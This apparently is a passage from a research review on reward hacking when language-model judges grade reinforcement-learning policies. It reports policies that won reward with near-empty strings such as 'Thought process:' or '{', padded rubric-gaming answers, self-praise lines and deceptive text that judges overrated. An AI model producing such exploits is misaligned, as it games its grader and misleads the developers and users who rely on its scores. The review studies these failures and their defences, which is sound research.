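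A small preference in the data can grow during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed such growth with a judge as the grader, though they did not train models on the three collections. They picked 20 admirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The one for social harmony, for example, rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

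The researchers used GRPO to train one copy of a small Llama model on each rubric and another copy on a rubric that favoured the opposite value. After 10 steps, the models trained on the admirable values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The gap grew to 1.66 points by step 500 and 2.95 by step 1,000, when the models trained on the admirable values agreed more in all 20 pairs. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and 20 values picked at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. The increase is modest, but it came from the wording of the rubrics, as no person had rewarded the models for agreeing.

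## Answer-checking judges that rewarded near-empty responses

Comparing a response with a known correct answer is much easier than rating advice. Developers use language models as judges for this because programs that compare answers are often too rigid. A program may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours", for example. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that the usual programs rejected about 14% of correct answers to maths problems. A language model can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently, but it may also accept a response that contains no answer.

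### A training run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when one of their training runs failed. The policy, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 30,000 questions. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family, received each question with a reference answer and the policy's response. It gave a reward of 1 if it judged that the response matched the reference answer and 0 if not.

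During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Zhao and colleagues then gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and the rest with similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

The policy probably found this exploit easily. Language models often begin a solution with such a phrase, so it only had to stop there. Once a few of these fragments had earned a reward, training made stopping early more likely.

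### Ten responses with no answer in them

To find out how common the flaw was, Zhao and colleagues wrote ten responses that contain no answer. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Three were the English openers "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution", and three were the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the answer to every question in five benchmarks, three in mathematics and two covering a wider range of subjects. Any acceptance was a mistake, so the false-positive rate is the share of questions on which the judge accepted the response.

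| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (dedicated judge) | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (dedicated judge) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
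| Multi-sub RM (dedicated judge) | 1.1% | 11.5% |

The averages combine very different results across subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space on 57.7% of problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, but accepted almost none of the ten responses on one of the broader benchmarks.

A judge's accuracy on genuine responses reveals little about how it treats empty ones. Five of the researchers graded 500 genuine responses by hand and compared their verdicts with the judges', using Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.88 and GPT-4o scored 0.90, although Qwen2.5-72B accepted the empty responses more than four times as often. Rubric judges can have the same weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a judge that was about 95% accurate on ordinary responses still gave credit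 to 15.1% of responses with no final answer.

Blocking the ten strings would not have solved the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases close in meaning to the English openers, and several of those also worked on GPT-4o. "Let's do this step by step." passed on half the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help either. The average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B passed near-empty responses fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

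### Judge size and the missing answer

Larger Qwen2.5 judges did not consistently accept fewer empty responses. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on genuine responses were barely better than chance. The acceptance rate for empty responses rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues offer a hypothesis for each stage. The smallest model compares the text literally and rejects anything that looks different. The next two detect loose similarities but can't check them, while the middle sizes compare carefully. The largest models tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. If their solution is right, it matches the reference and the verdict is yes, whatever the policy wrote. The researchers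 occasionally saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this.

To test whether the judge passed near-empty responses because it was solving the question itself, the researchers removed the question from the prompt. The average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B passed these responses fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so solving the question can't be the whole explanation. Leaving out the question is also a poor remedy for open-ended tasks, where a judge often needs it to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

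In a later experiment, Li, Wu and Liu (2025, *AdvJudge-Zero*) trained policies against the judge General-Verifier, and all five runs collapsed. The policies produced solutions that stopped before reaching an answer, and the judge made up an answer while grading and then approved it.

Huang and colleagues found that larger general-purpose judges usually did better. Across 13 kinds of junk response, Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% on average. The junk differed from that used by Zhao and colleagues, but Huang and colleagues also left the question out of these judges' prompts, the change that helped most in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The largest models' poor results in those experiments may therefore depend on having the question in the prompt.

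### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues repaired the flaw with extra training data. They started with the 160,000 graded responses that other researchers had used to train Multi-sub RM. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only the first sentence and labelled it wrong. A typical example is a statement that "we need to find the mode, median, and average". They checked that none of the ten test responses was among these sentences, then trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data and called the results Master-RM.

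The 7-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average, and its highest rate for any one response on any benchmark was 2.9%. For the 32-billion-parameter version, these rates were 0.8% and 5.4%. Neither became too strict with genuine answers. The smaller version matched GPT-4o's level of agreement with the human graders.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from ordinary training in grading rather than from the truncated sentences. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and was trained only on the original data, had an average rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the model before any such training. The 12.6% was measured with a slightly different prompt.

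This matters more for exploits that nobody foresaw. Li and colleagues tested the smaller Master-RM on a large pool of other short strings. It accepted at least one string on 2% to 10% of the problems, depending on the benchmark, while most of the general-purpose judges in the same test accepted at least one on more than 90%. But Multi-sub RM did almost as well, at 2% to 11%. The truncated sentences protected against exploits that resembled them but added little protection against others.

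*Checking the Checkers* also points out that Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judge only on fixed responses and never trained a policy against it. A policy produces new kinds of response as it trains, and no fixed test can include them all.

### Newer judges

The ten responses still worked on Qwen3-30B, a next-generation open model released in 2025. When Li and colleagues submitted them, it accepted at least one on 79% to 98% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. This measure counts a problem if any of the ten responses succeeds, so it gives higher figures than the averages in the table above. They also trained a small policy ten times on maths problems, using this judge's verdicts as the reward, and five of the runs collapsed. In these runs and ten more on GSM8K, 88% of the responses that the judge wrongly accepted were completely empty.

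In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two models released in 2026 on 471 maths problems. They used Huang and colleagues' prompt, which omits the question and tells the judge to reject nonsense. They also gave this prompt to Qwen2.5-7B, so the three models can be compared directly.

| Judge | Accepts "Thought process:" | Accepts "{" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 86% | 69% |
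| Qwen3.6-35B (2026) | 3.2% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 1.5% | 0% |

Qwen3.8-27B is nearly immune to the 14 strings that Lyu and colleagues tried. Qwen3.6-35B rejects "Thought process:" nearly every time but accepts a single curly bracket on most problems, so testing only the famous strings can miss a judge's weaknesses. Acceptance rates have fallen in the newest of these models, but not steadily and not for every string. Both retests cover only open models, not current proprietary judges.

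The figures also depend heavily on the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems here, but Zhao and colleagues measured 12.1% for the same model on MATH with a different prompt that also left out the question. A developer can't rely on a published rate and has to test the judge with the prompt that training will use.

### Which flaw a policy finds

A judge can have a serious flaw that a policy never learns to exploit. Huang and colleagues trained a small judge on graded answers, which made it more accurate, and then used it as a grader alongside a program. After about 450 steps, the training score rose sharply while the reference score, from GPT-4o, fell. The policy had learned to reply with "{" or long gibberish. Before its extra training, the judge had also accepted a lot of junk, but the policy trained against that version never exploited this.

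Lyu and colleagues explain such differences with a simple product. Since training can reinforce only what the policy produces and the judge accepts, they define the exposure of a useless response as

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

where $N$ is the number of responses in each training step, $p$ is the share of the policy's responses that consist of the pattern, and $f$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. The result is the number of undeserved rewards to expect per step at the start of training.

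In one run with 256 responses per step and Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, "{" made up 2.46% of the policy's responses and the judge accepted it 69% of the time, or about 4.3 expected acceptances per step. The judge accepted "Thought process:" more often, 86% of the time, but it made up only 0.66% of responses, or about 1.5 expected acceptances per step. The policy adopted "{" first, at step 40, and later replaced it with "Thought process:". Once most responses in a group were "{", only something the judge accepted even more often could score above the group's average.

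In the 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the first exploit to do so was always the pattern with the highest exposure, but in only six of those runs was it the pattern that the judge accepted most often. This fits Huang and colleagues' results, since their retrained judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original judge accepted it on 13%.

Exploits took hold only on hard questions. When most honest attempts at a question fail, an accepted "{" may be the only rewarded response in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. The advantage is smaller on easy questions because honest attempts earn rewards too. In these runs, an accepted exploit counted for about 2.6 times as much on a hard question as on an easy one.

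Lyu and colleagues first had to fine-tune the policy on these patterns. Their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model had produced such responses only 19 times in 174,760, and without the fine-tuning no exploit appeared within 300 steps. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often these exploits arise naturally. The larger policies studied by Zhao and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues found them without being fine-tuned on them first.

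### Closer to a software bug than to deception

These exploits are reward hacking, but they have little in common with the manipulation Cotra forecast. "Thought process:" contains no claim, so it can't mislead anyone about what is true, and a human rater would reject it immediately. The policy also produced the same two words whatever the question was, which required no awareness that a grader existed.

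A judge that rewards near-empty responses resembles a program that handles every sensible input correctly but fails on an empty one. Testers find such bugs by feeding a program random input until something breaks. Reinforcement learning similarly tries many responses on a judge, but it also trains the model to repeat the ones the judge wrongly rewards. A developer who looks at the responses will notice the problem quickly, because they have shrunk to a few words.

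The case supports one premise of Cotra's argument, that training will find and reinforce a grader's systematic errors. It also involves a kind of error that she did not discuss. Replacing people with AI judges introduces weaknesses that no person has and may not remove the human ones.

Some of the patterns that Lyu and colleagues planted look much more like deception. In two runs, the policy's first exploit was the sentence "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." But the policy had picked up this sentence from fine-tuning, and training reinforced it, as it did "{", because the policy produced it often enough and the judge accepted it.

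## Rubric rewards under a weak judge and a strong judge

Reward hacking is harder to spot in a policy trained on rubric scores than in one that answers every question with "Thought process:", because the rubric-trained policy usually writes long, plausible answers and a reader can't see at a glance how much of its score it deserves. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained the same model against a weak judge and a strong one. They separated the credit it gained through judging errors from the credit it gained because the rubrics left something out.

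### Two judges and a panel

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts in some runs and about 19,800 science prompts in others. Each prompt came with a rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. The policy saw only the prompt, so it had to learn from its scores what the rubrics tended to reward.

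To choose the judges, the researchers had several models grade the original model's responses to 1,000 prompts in each field, then compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% of criteria in both fields. It costs much more to run, which is partly why developers often use models like GPT-4o-mini instead.

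There were four main runs, one for each combination of judge and field, all with identical training settings. The panel, which took no part in training, graded the policy every 25 steps on 300 test prompts per field, using the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training judge. Any gap between the training score and the panel's reference score therefore comes from differences in how the training judge and the panel apply the criteria.

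### The exploitation rate

To separate real improvement from undeserved credit, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria that the training judge credits at one checkpoint and did not credit at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

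Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge has newly credited it, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt.

Suppose the judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 40 between two checkpoints. The panel unanimously rejects criteria with a weight of 26, splits on criteria with a weight of 4 and accepts the other 10. The exploitation rate is 26/40, or 65%. Split verdicts are not counted as exploitation, so the measure is conservative.

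| Field and training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The trends are more informative than the levels. A judge that is inconsistent on borderline criteria will keep giving new credit by mistake, even if the policy has learned nothing about the judge's weaknesses. The share of new credit that is mistaken can also rise because real improvements run out. But inconsistency alone would not push the training score steadily upward, and under the weak judge that score kept climbing until the end or very near it. The reference score stopped climbing earlier. In the medical run it rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, and in the science run it rose only from 0.30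 to 0.36 before levelling off. Under the strong judge, the training and reference scores moved closely together.

Training with the weak judge still improved the policy, whose reference score ended well above where it started. The pattern was the same on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

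Using a larger policy did not reduce exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with versions of the policy that had 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher reference scores, but at all three sizes the exploitation rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Even 32 billion parameters is small compared with the leading models, and all three policies belong to one family. Reliance on one family is a weakness throughout this research, since 44 of the 46 policy-training studies counted in *Checking the Checkers* use a Qwen model. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so chance may explain some of the detail, but it is unlikely to explain the main contrast, which appeared in both fields.

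### How far to trust the panel

The panel consists of language models too, so the researchers compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising passes and fails. The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members used to check it. The panel's unanimous verdicts also scored about the same, at 80.5 and 80.3.

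This makes the rates under the strong judge hard to interpret. When the panel rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B credited, it isn't clear that an expert would agree with the panel. Training favours responses that exploit the training judge's mistakes rather than the panel's, which makes the panel more likely to be right, but some of the 15–28% is probably ordinary disagreement between graders of similar quality. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is more convincing because experts agreed with that judge less and the HealthBench score fell.

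Unanimity among three leading models is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

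$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. So three judges from three companies carried about as much information as one and a half independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found much the same in a panel of nine, which was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced hardly any such cases.

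Neither of these studies graded responses against rubrics, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the problem does. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, which is correct if only split verdicts are considered, but errors that the panel members share could make the true rates higher or lower.

### Three kinds of judging error

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the panel unanimously rejected it. For each, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the criterion and the judges' written explanations, and asked it for one sentence on why the training judge was wrong. They then sorted its answers into three kinds of error.

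One criterion from the medical rubrics can illustrate all three. It asks the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. (The responses below are invented.)

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion**, 36.0% of cases. The response gives the fact about plasma but doesn't mention dilution, and the judge credits the criterion anyway.
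- **Treating something implicit as explicit**, 34.6%. The response says that blood becomes more dilute in pregnancy, and the judge supplies the missing explanation itself.
- **Imprecise matching**, 29.4%. The response says that pregnancy puts extra demands on the circulation, and the judge accepts it because the topic is right.

The most common error, at 32.9% of cases, was marking a two-part criterion as met when only one part was. The judges did this even though their instructions said that every part had to be met. A firmer instruction may therefore not help much, and splitting such criteria in two when writing the rubric looks more promising.

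GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed between fields or during training. The policy seems to have produced more and more text that nearly met a criterion, which the judge then accepted as meeting it. If the policy had discovered a special trick, one type of error should have grown at the expense of the others, as happened with the judges that accepted a curly bracket. A developer who pays for a better judge can therefore expect fewer errors, but of the same types.

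Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a general difficulty of grading with rubrics, not the weaknesses of one model. That may be right, but they compared only two judges, both made by OpenAI. The percentages are also less reliable than they look, because the categories overlap and because GPT-5.4 was diagnosing errors it had helped to identify as a panel member. The categories overlap in that a judge that overlooks a missing half may have inferred it from the context.

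### How much a stronger judge helps

A better judge also helped in other experiments, though by different amounts. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school maths problems. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the known answer, which Wang could use to check every verdict.

After 100 to 150 training steps, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 98–99% of the wrong solutions. A 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family accepted about half, up from about a fifth at the start. The wrong solutions they accepted looked plausible. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The policy's accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of policy and judge. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead,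 the larger policy gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one still made no clear gain.

Across model families, a judge's size was a poor guide to how well it resisted hacking. Two other judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended up accepting 89% and 76% of wrong solutions. Judges that were better, before training, at scoring correct solutions above incorrect ones tended to resist hacking better. The rank correlation between this ability and how much the policy eventually fooled the judge was −0.69, though with only 12 pairings the uncertainty is large.

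Wang also tested a rival idea, that what matters is how much more capable the judge is than the policy. In two comparisons planned in advance, hacking took hold sooner in the pairing with the larger gap in ability. This fits with Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that the exploitation rate climbed just as much when they changed the policy's size and kept the same judge. Wang acknowledges that twelve pairings are too few to settle the matter.

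Beyond a certain point, a stronger judge may add little. *RANGER* (2026) describes an agent that learns to retrieve information from a graph, with a language model scoring what it finds. The agent did much better with a judge of 24 billion parameters than with one of 8 billion, but a judge of 128 billion brought only a marginal further improvement. The smallest judge also scored most leniently. In *QUBRIC* (2026), which trained policies on rubrics, three different judges led to policies of similar quality. One of them, a Claude Sonnet model, gave longer responses higher scores, and the policy trained with it reached its length limit more often.

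Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned judges of several sizes to imitate the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong judge, and used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference. Every policy trained with a judge that gave a score straight away ended up hacking that judge. A larger judge only delayed the hacking and let the policy reach a higher peak first.

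When Liu and colleagues read the responses of one policy trained with a judge that reasoned before scoring, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks and was writing deceptive text that both its training judge and GPT-OSS-120B overrated. The reference score had kept rising with such judges, so the usual test would have found no hacking. The policy had only 8 billion parameters and had never trained against GPT-OSS-120B directly. The same tactics won it high marks from GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark.

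The reference scores in that experiment began to climb quickly only after about 700 to 1,000 steps, while Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs ended by step 475. Steps aren't strictly comparable between such different set-ups, but a flat exploitation rate over 475 steps doesn't guarantee that the rate would stay flat for much longer with GPT-OSS-120B.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Calculating the exploitation rate is expensive because three leading models have to grade every response at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge. It compares what the policy writes when given the rubric with what it would write without the rubric.

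At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric into the system prompt and sample ten responses to each of 300 test prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those responses, first with the rubric in view and then without it. The gap is the average difference

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\,\ell_{\text{without}}(o) - \ell_{\text{with}}(o)\,\right]$$

where $\ell(o)$ is the average log-probability per token of response $o$. It is normally negative, since the policy wrote the responses with the rubric in view and finds them less probable without it. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the average log-probability is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, so the gap is −0.4. If later in training the second figure has risen to −0.9 and the first has not moved, the gap is −0.1. The policy has come closer to writing unprompted what it would write if it had read the criteria.

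The gap should move towards zero as long as the policy is learning what the rubrics ask for. Once the policy starts to specialise in text that the judge wrongly credits, it stops getting closer to a response written to meet the criteria, so the gap stalls or widens again. A developer who sees this can stop training and keep the best checkpoint.

In the four main runs, the gap followed the reference score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and was closest to zero within 100 steps of the reference score's peak. The training score was not a usable warning under the weak judge because it kept rising after the reference score began to fall. In the weak-judge medical runs, choosing a checkpoint by the gap gave exactly the right one for two of the three policy sizes and one 75 steps too early for the third.

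The gap could also close if the responses written with the rubric in view got worse. The researchers had the panel grade these responses in the weak-judge runs, and their quality held steady. Before any training, the medical model scored 0.75 when it could see the criteria. Without them, it never scored above 0.38 during training against the weak judge. The model could already write most of what the rubrics called for, but it lacked information about what that was.

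Because the method takes the policy's attempt to satisfy the rubric as the target, a developer can't use it to detect that the rubric rewards the wrong things. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing to the end of training, even though the answers were getting worse by another measure.

### Better rubric scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy of the strong-judge medical run with the original model on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without them.

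The rubric-free judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. All three judges gave the same direction of change for completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. The same models favoured the trained policy when they had the rubrics, so the conflict comes from the rubrics, which rewarded something other than what these models favoured when they judged the whole answer without them.

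Overall quality, as scored by GPT-5.4, fell less when the training judge was stronger. In medicine it fell 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science it fell 1.65 and 0.31 points. But even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the policy before training.

Some of the reversal may come from the rubric-free judges' instructions, which favoured concise answers in a way that the training rubrics did not. The judges rated conciseness as one of five qualities and based factual correctness on the number of false claims in the response. They were also instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. A longer response could therefore lose marks for factual correctness even if the share of its claims that were false stayed the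 same. This is a sensible way to grade medical advice. On HealthBench prompts, the same comparison gave a much smaller fall in overall quality, from 4.64 to 4.41.

### What the rubrics pay for

To explain this result, the researchers first had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by type. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to check for errors, or that forbid something, accounted for only 8.6%. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than to list every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

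Over the strong-judge medical run, the policy improved on the heavily weighted criteria, which require a response to contain something. The share of these it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Longer answers contained more claims, and so more false ones. But when the researchers followed individual prompts through training, meeting more of the "contain something" criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false. The policy seems to have learned to include more content at about its usual level of accuracy. This resembles a student writing down everything remotely relevant because the examiner gives marks for each correct point and deducts none for errors. It is quite different from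 the manipulation Cotra forecast.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that all of this is correlational, since they never changed the rubrics to see whether the answers would improve. A follow-up study, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), tested the cause experimentally. It trained newer Qwen3 models on medical rubrics with a different judge and repeated the main medical runs three times. On HealthBench, the smaller model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed criteria for each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician-agreed criteria that measure whether the response gets the main decision right. When told only "My baby has a fever", a trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

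These researchers attribute this to the reward being a weighted sum, which lets a policy that misses the decision that matters make up the points with easier items. To check this, they edited the untrained model's answers and measured the change in reward. Naming a concrete item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

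They then retrained the model, keeping the wording of every criterion and changing only how the reward combined them. When related criteria counted only if all of them were met, the score on the physicians' criteria recovered from 26.0 to 34.9. When the judge read the whole list and gave a single score, it recovered to 36.7. Cutting the length of responses by 42% raised it only to 27.1, so length alone did not cause the drop.

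This is better evidence than a correlation, and it shows that adding up separate criteria causes part of the loss. But one change recovered only about a third of the loss and the other about two fifths, so the rubrics' omission of important faults could still explain much of the rest. In science, combining the same criteria differently helped much less. In creative and other writing, the policy trained on the ordinary weighted sum improved, with no such loss.

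*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also repeated the comparison without rubrics, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna as judges. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of pairs respectively, so the reversal doesn't depend on the panel or instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues used. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1%, so whether rubric training appears to have made the answers better or worse currently depends on the judge.

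## Judges with planted biases: which ones a model learns to exploit

When two capable judges disagree about whether training has improved a model's answers, the scores alone don't show which judge is right. Nobody has a full list of an ordinary judge's biases either, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when the exploitation began. In June 2026 a research group released CHERRL, the Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL, which addresses these problems by deliberately giving a judge a known bias.

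### A clean score plus a bonus

CHERRL uses two judges. The first scores each response against its rubric. The second checks only whether the response has a feature that the developers have chosen. The policy's reward is

$$R = J + \alpha\, b$$

where $J$ is the first judge's score, between 0 and 1, and $b$ is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the bonus, $\alpha$, was 0.5 in the main runs. The policy trains on $R$, while the developers keep $J$ as the reference score, so they know how much of each reward comes from the bias.

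They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. The prompts came from HealthBench and from VerInstruct, a set of instructions with constraints on the response. On each dataset they tried four features: certain words, a three-part layout, a polite or reassuring closing, and self-praise (a statement that the response does what was asked). For the first feature, they used "empower" and related words on VerInstruct and closings built on "feel free" on HealthBench.

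The first judge's score is free of the planted bias, but the judge may well have natural biases of its own. As a check, two of the developers graded responses from 24 randomly chosen steps by hand. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

### Dating the start of hacking

CHERRL dates the onset of hacking with two signals. The first is the average gap between the reward and the clean score. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that about a fifth of the responses receive the bonus. The second is the share of high-scoring responses (those with a reward of at least 0.99) that contain the feature, according to a simple text-matching program. Both signals are averaged over five neighbouring steps, and the onset is the first step at which both have reached their thresholds.

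Any choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, so the developers tried three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They took the most common result among the 12 combinations as the onset, and the earliest and latest as its range. The two signals overlap considerably because both rise as more responses contain the feature, but one relies on a judge and the other on text matching, so a fault in either is less likely to produce a false onset.

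| Rewarded feature | Onset on HealthBench (range) | Onset on VerInstruct (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Polite closing | step 68 (68–79) | no hacking |
| Certain words | step 91 (91–95) | step 116 (115–161) |
| Three-part layout | no hacking | step 301 (301–443) |
| Self-praise | step 460 (460–466) | step 478 (478–492) |

Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, and it made the models worse at their actual task. The policy scored 47.4 on HealthBench after training with the clean judge alone, but 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

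The formula doesn't make such a loss inevitable, since a good answer can earn the bonus too. But a response with a clean score of 0.4 and the bonus gets 0.9, which beats a better response with a clean score of 0.8 and no bonus. As long as only some responses in a group earn the bonus, it accounts for most of the difference in their rewards, so answer quality has little influence on what GRPO reinforces.

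Each onset comes from a single run, so small differences between them mean little. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, repeated runs in which small models could cheat on coding tests, and the onset varied considerably even with identical settings. Two estimates of a setting's typical onset, each from a separate set of five runs, differed by 24% on average. The gap between steps 68 and 91 could easily be chance, but the gap between 91 and 460 is almost certainly too large to be.

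### Why some biases are found sooner

CHERRL's developers argue that a policy discovers a bias sooner if the feature already tends to accompany good answers early in training. They measure this with an odds ratio. The odds of a feature are the number of responses that have it divided by the number that don't, and the ratio compares the odds among good answers with the odds among the rest. Suppose, to invent some figures, that "feel free" appears in 30 of 100 good answers and 20 of 100 others. Then

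$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{30/70}{20/80} \approx 1.7$$

If the ratio is above 1, responses with the feature already tend to have higher clean scores, and the bonus adds to that advantage. If it is below 1, they tend to have lower clean scores, which cancels part of the bonus.

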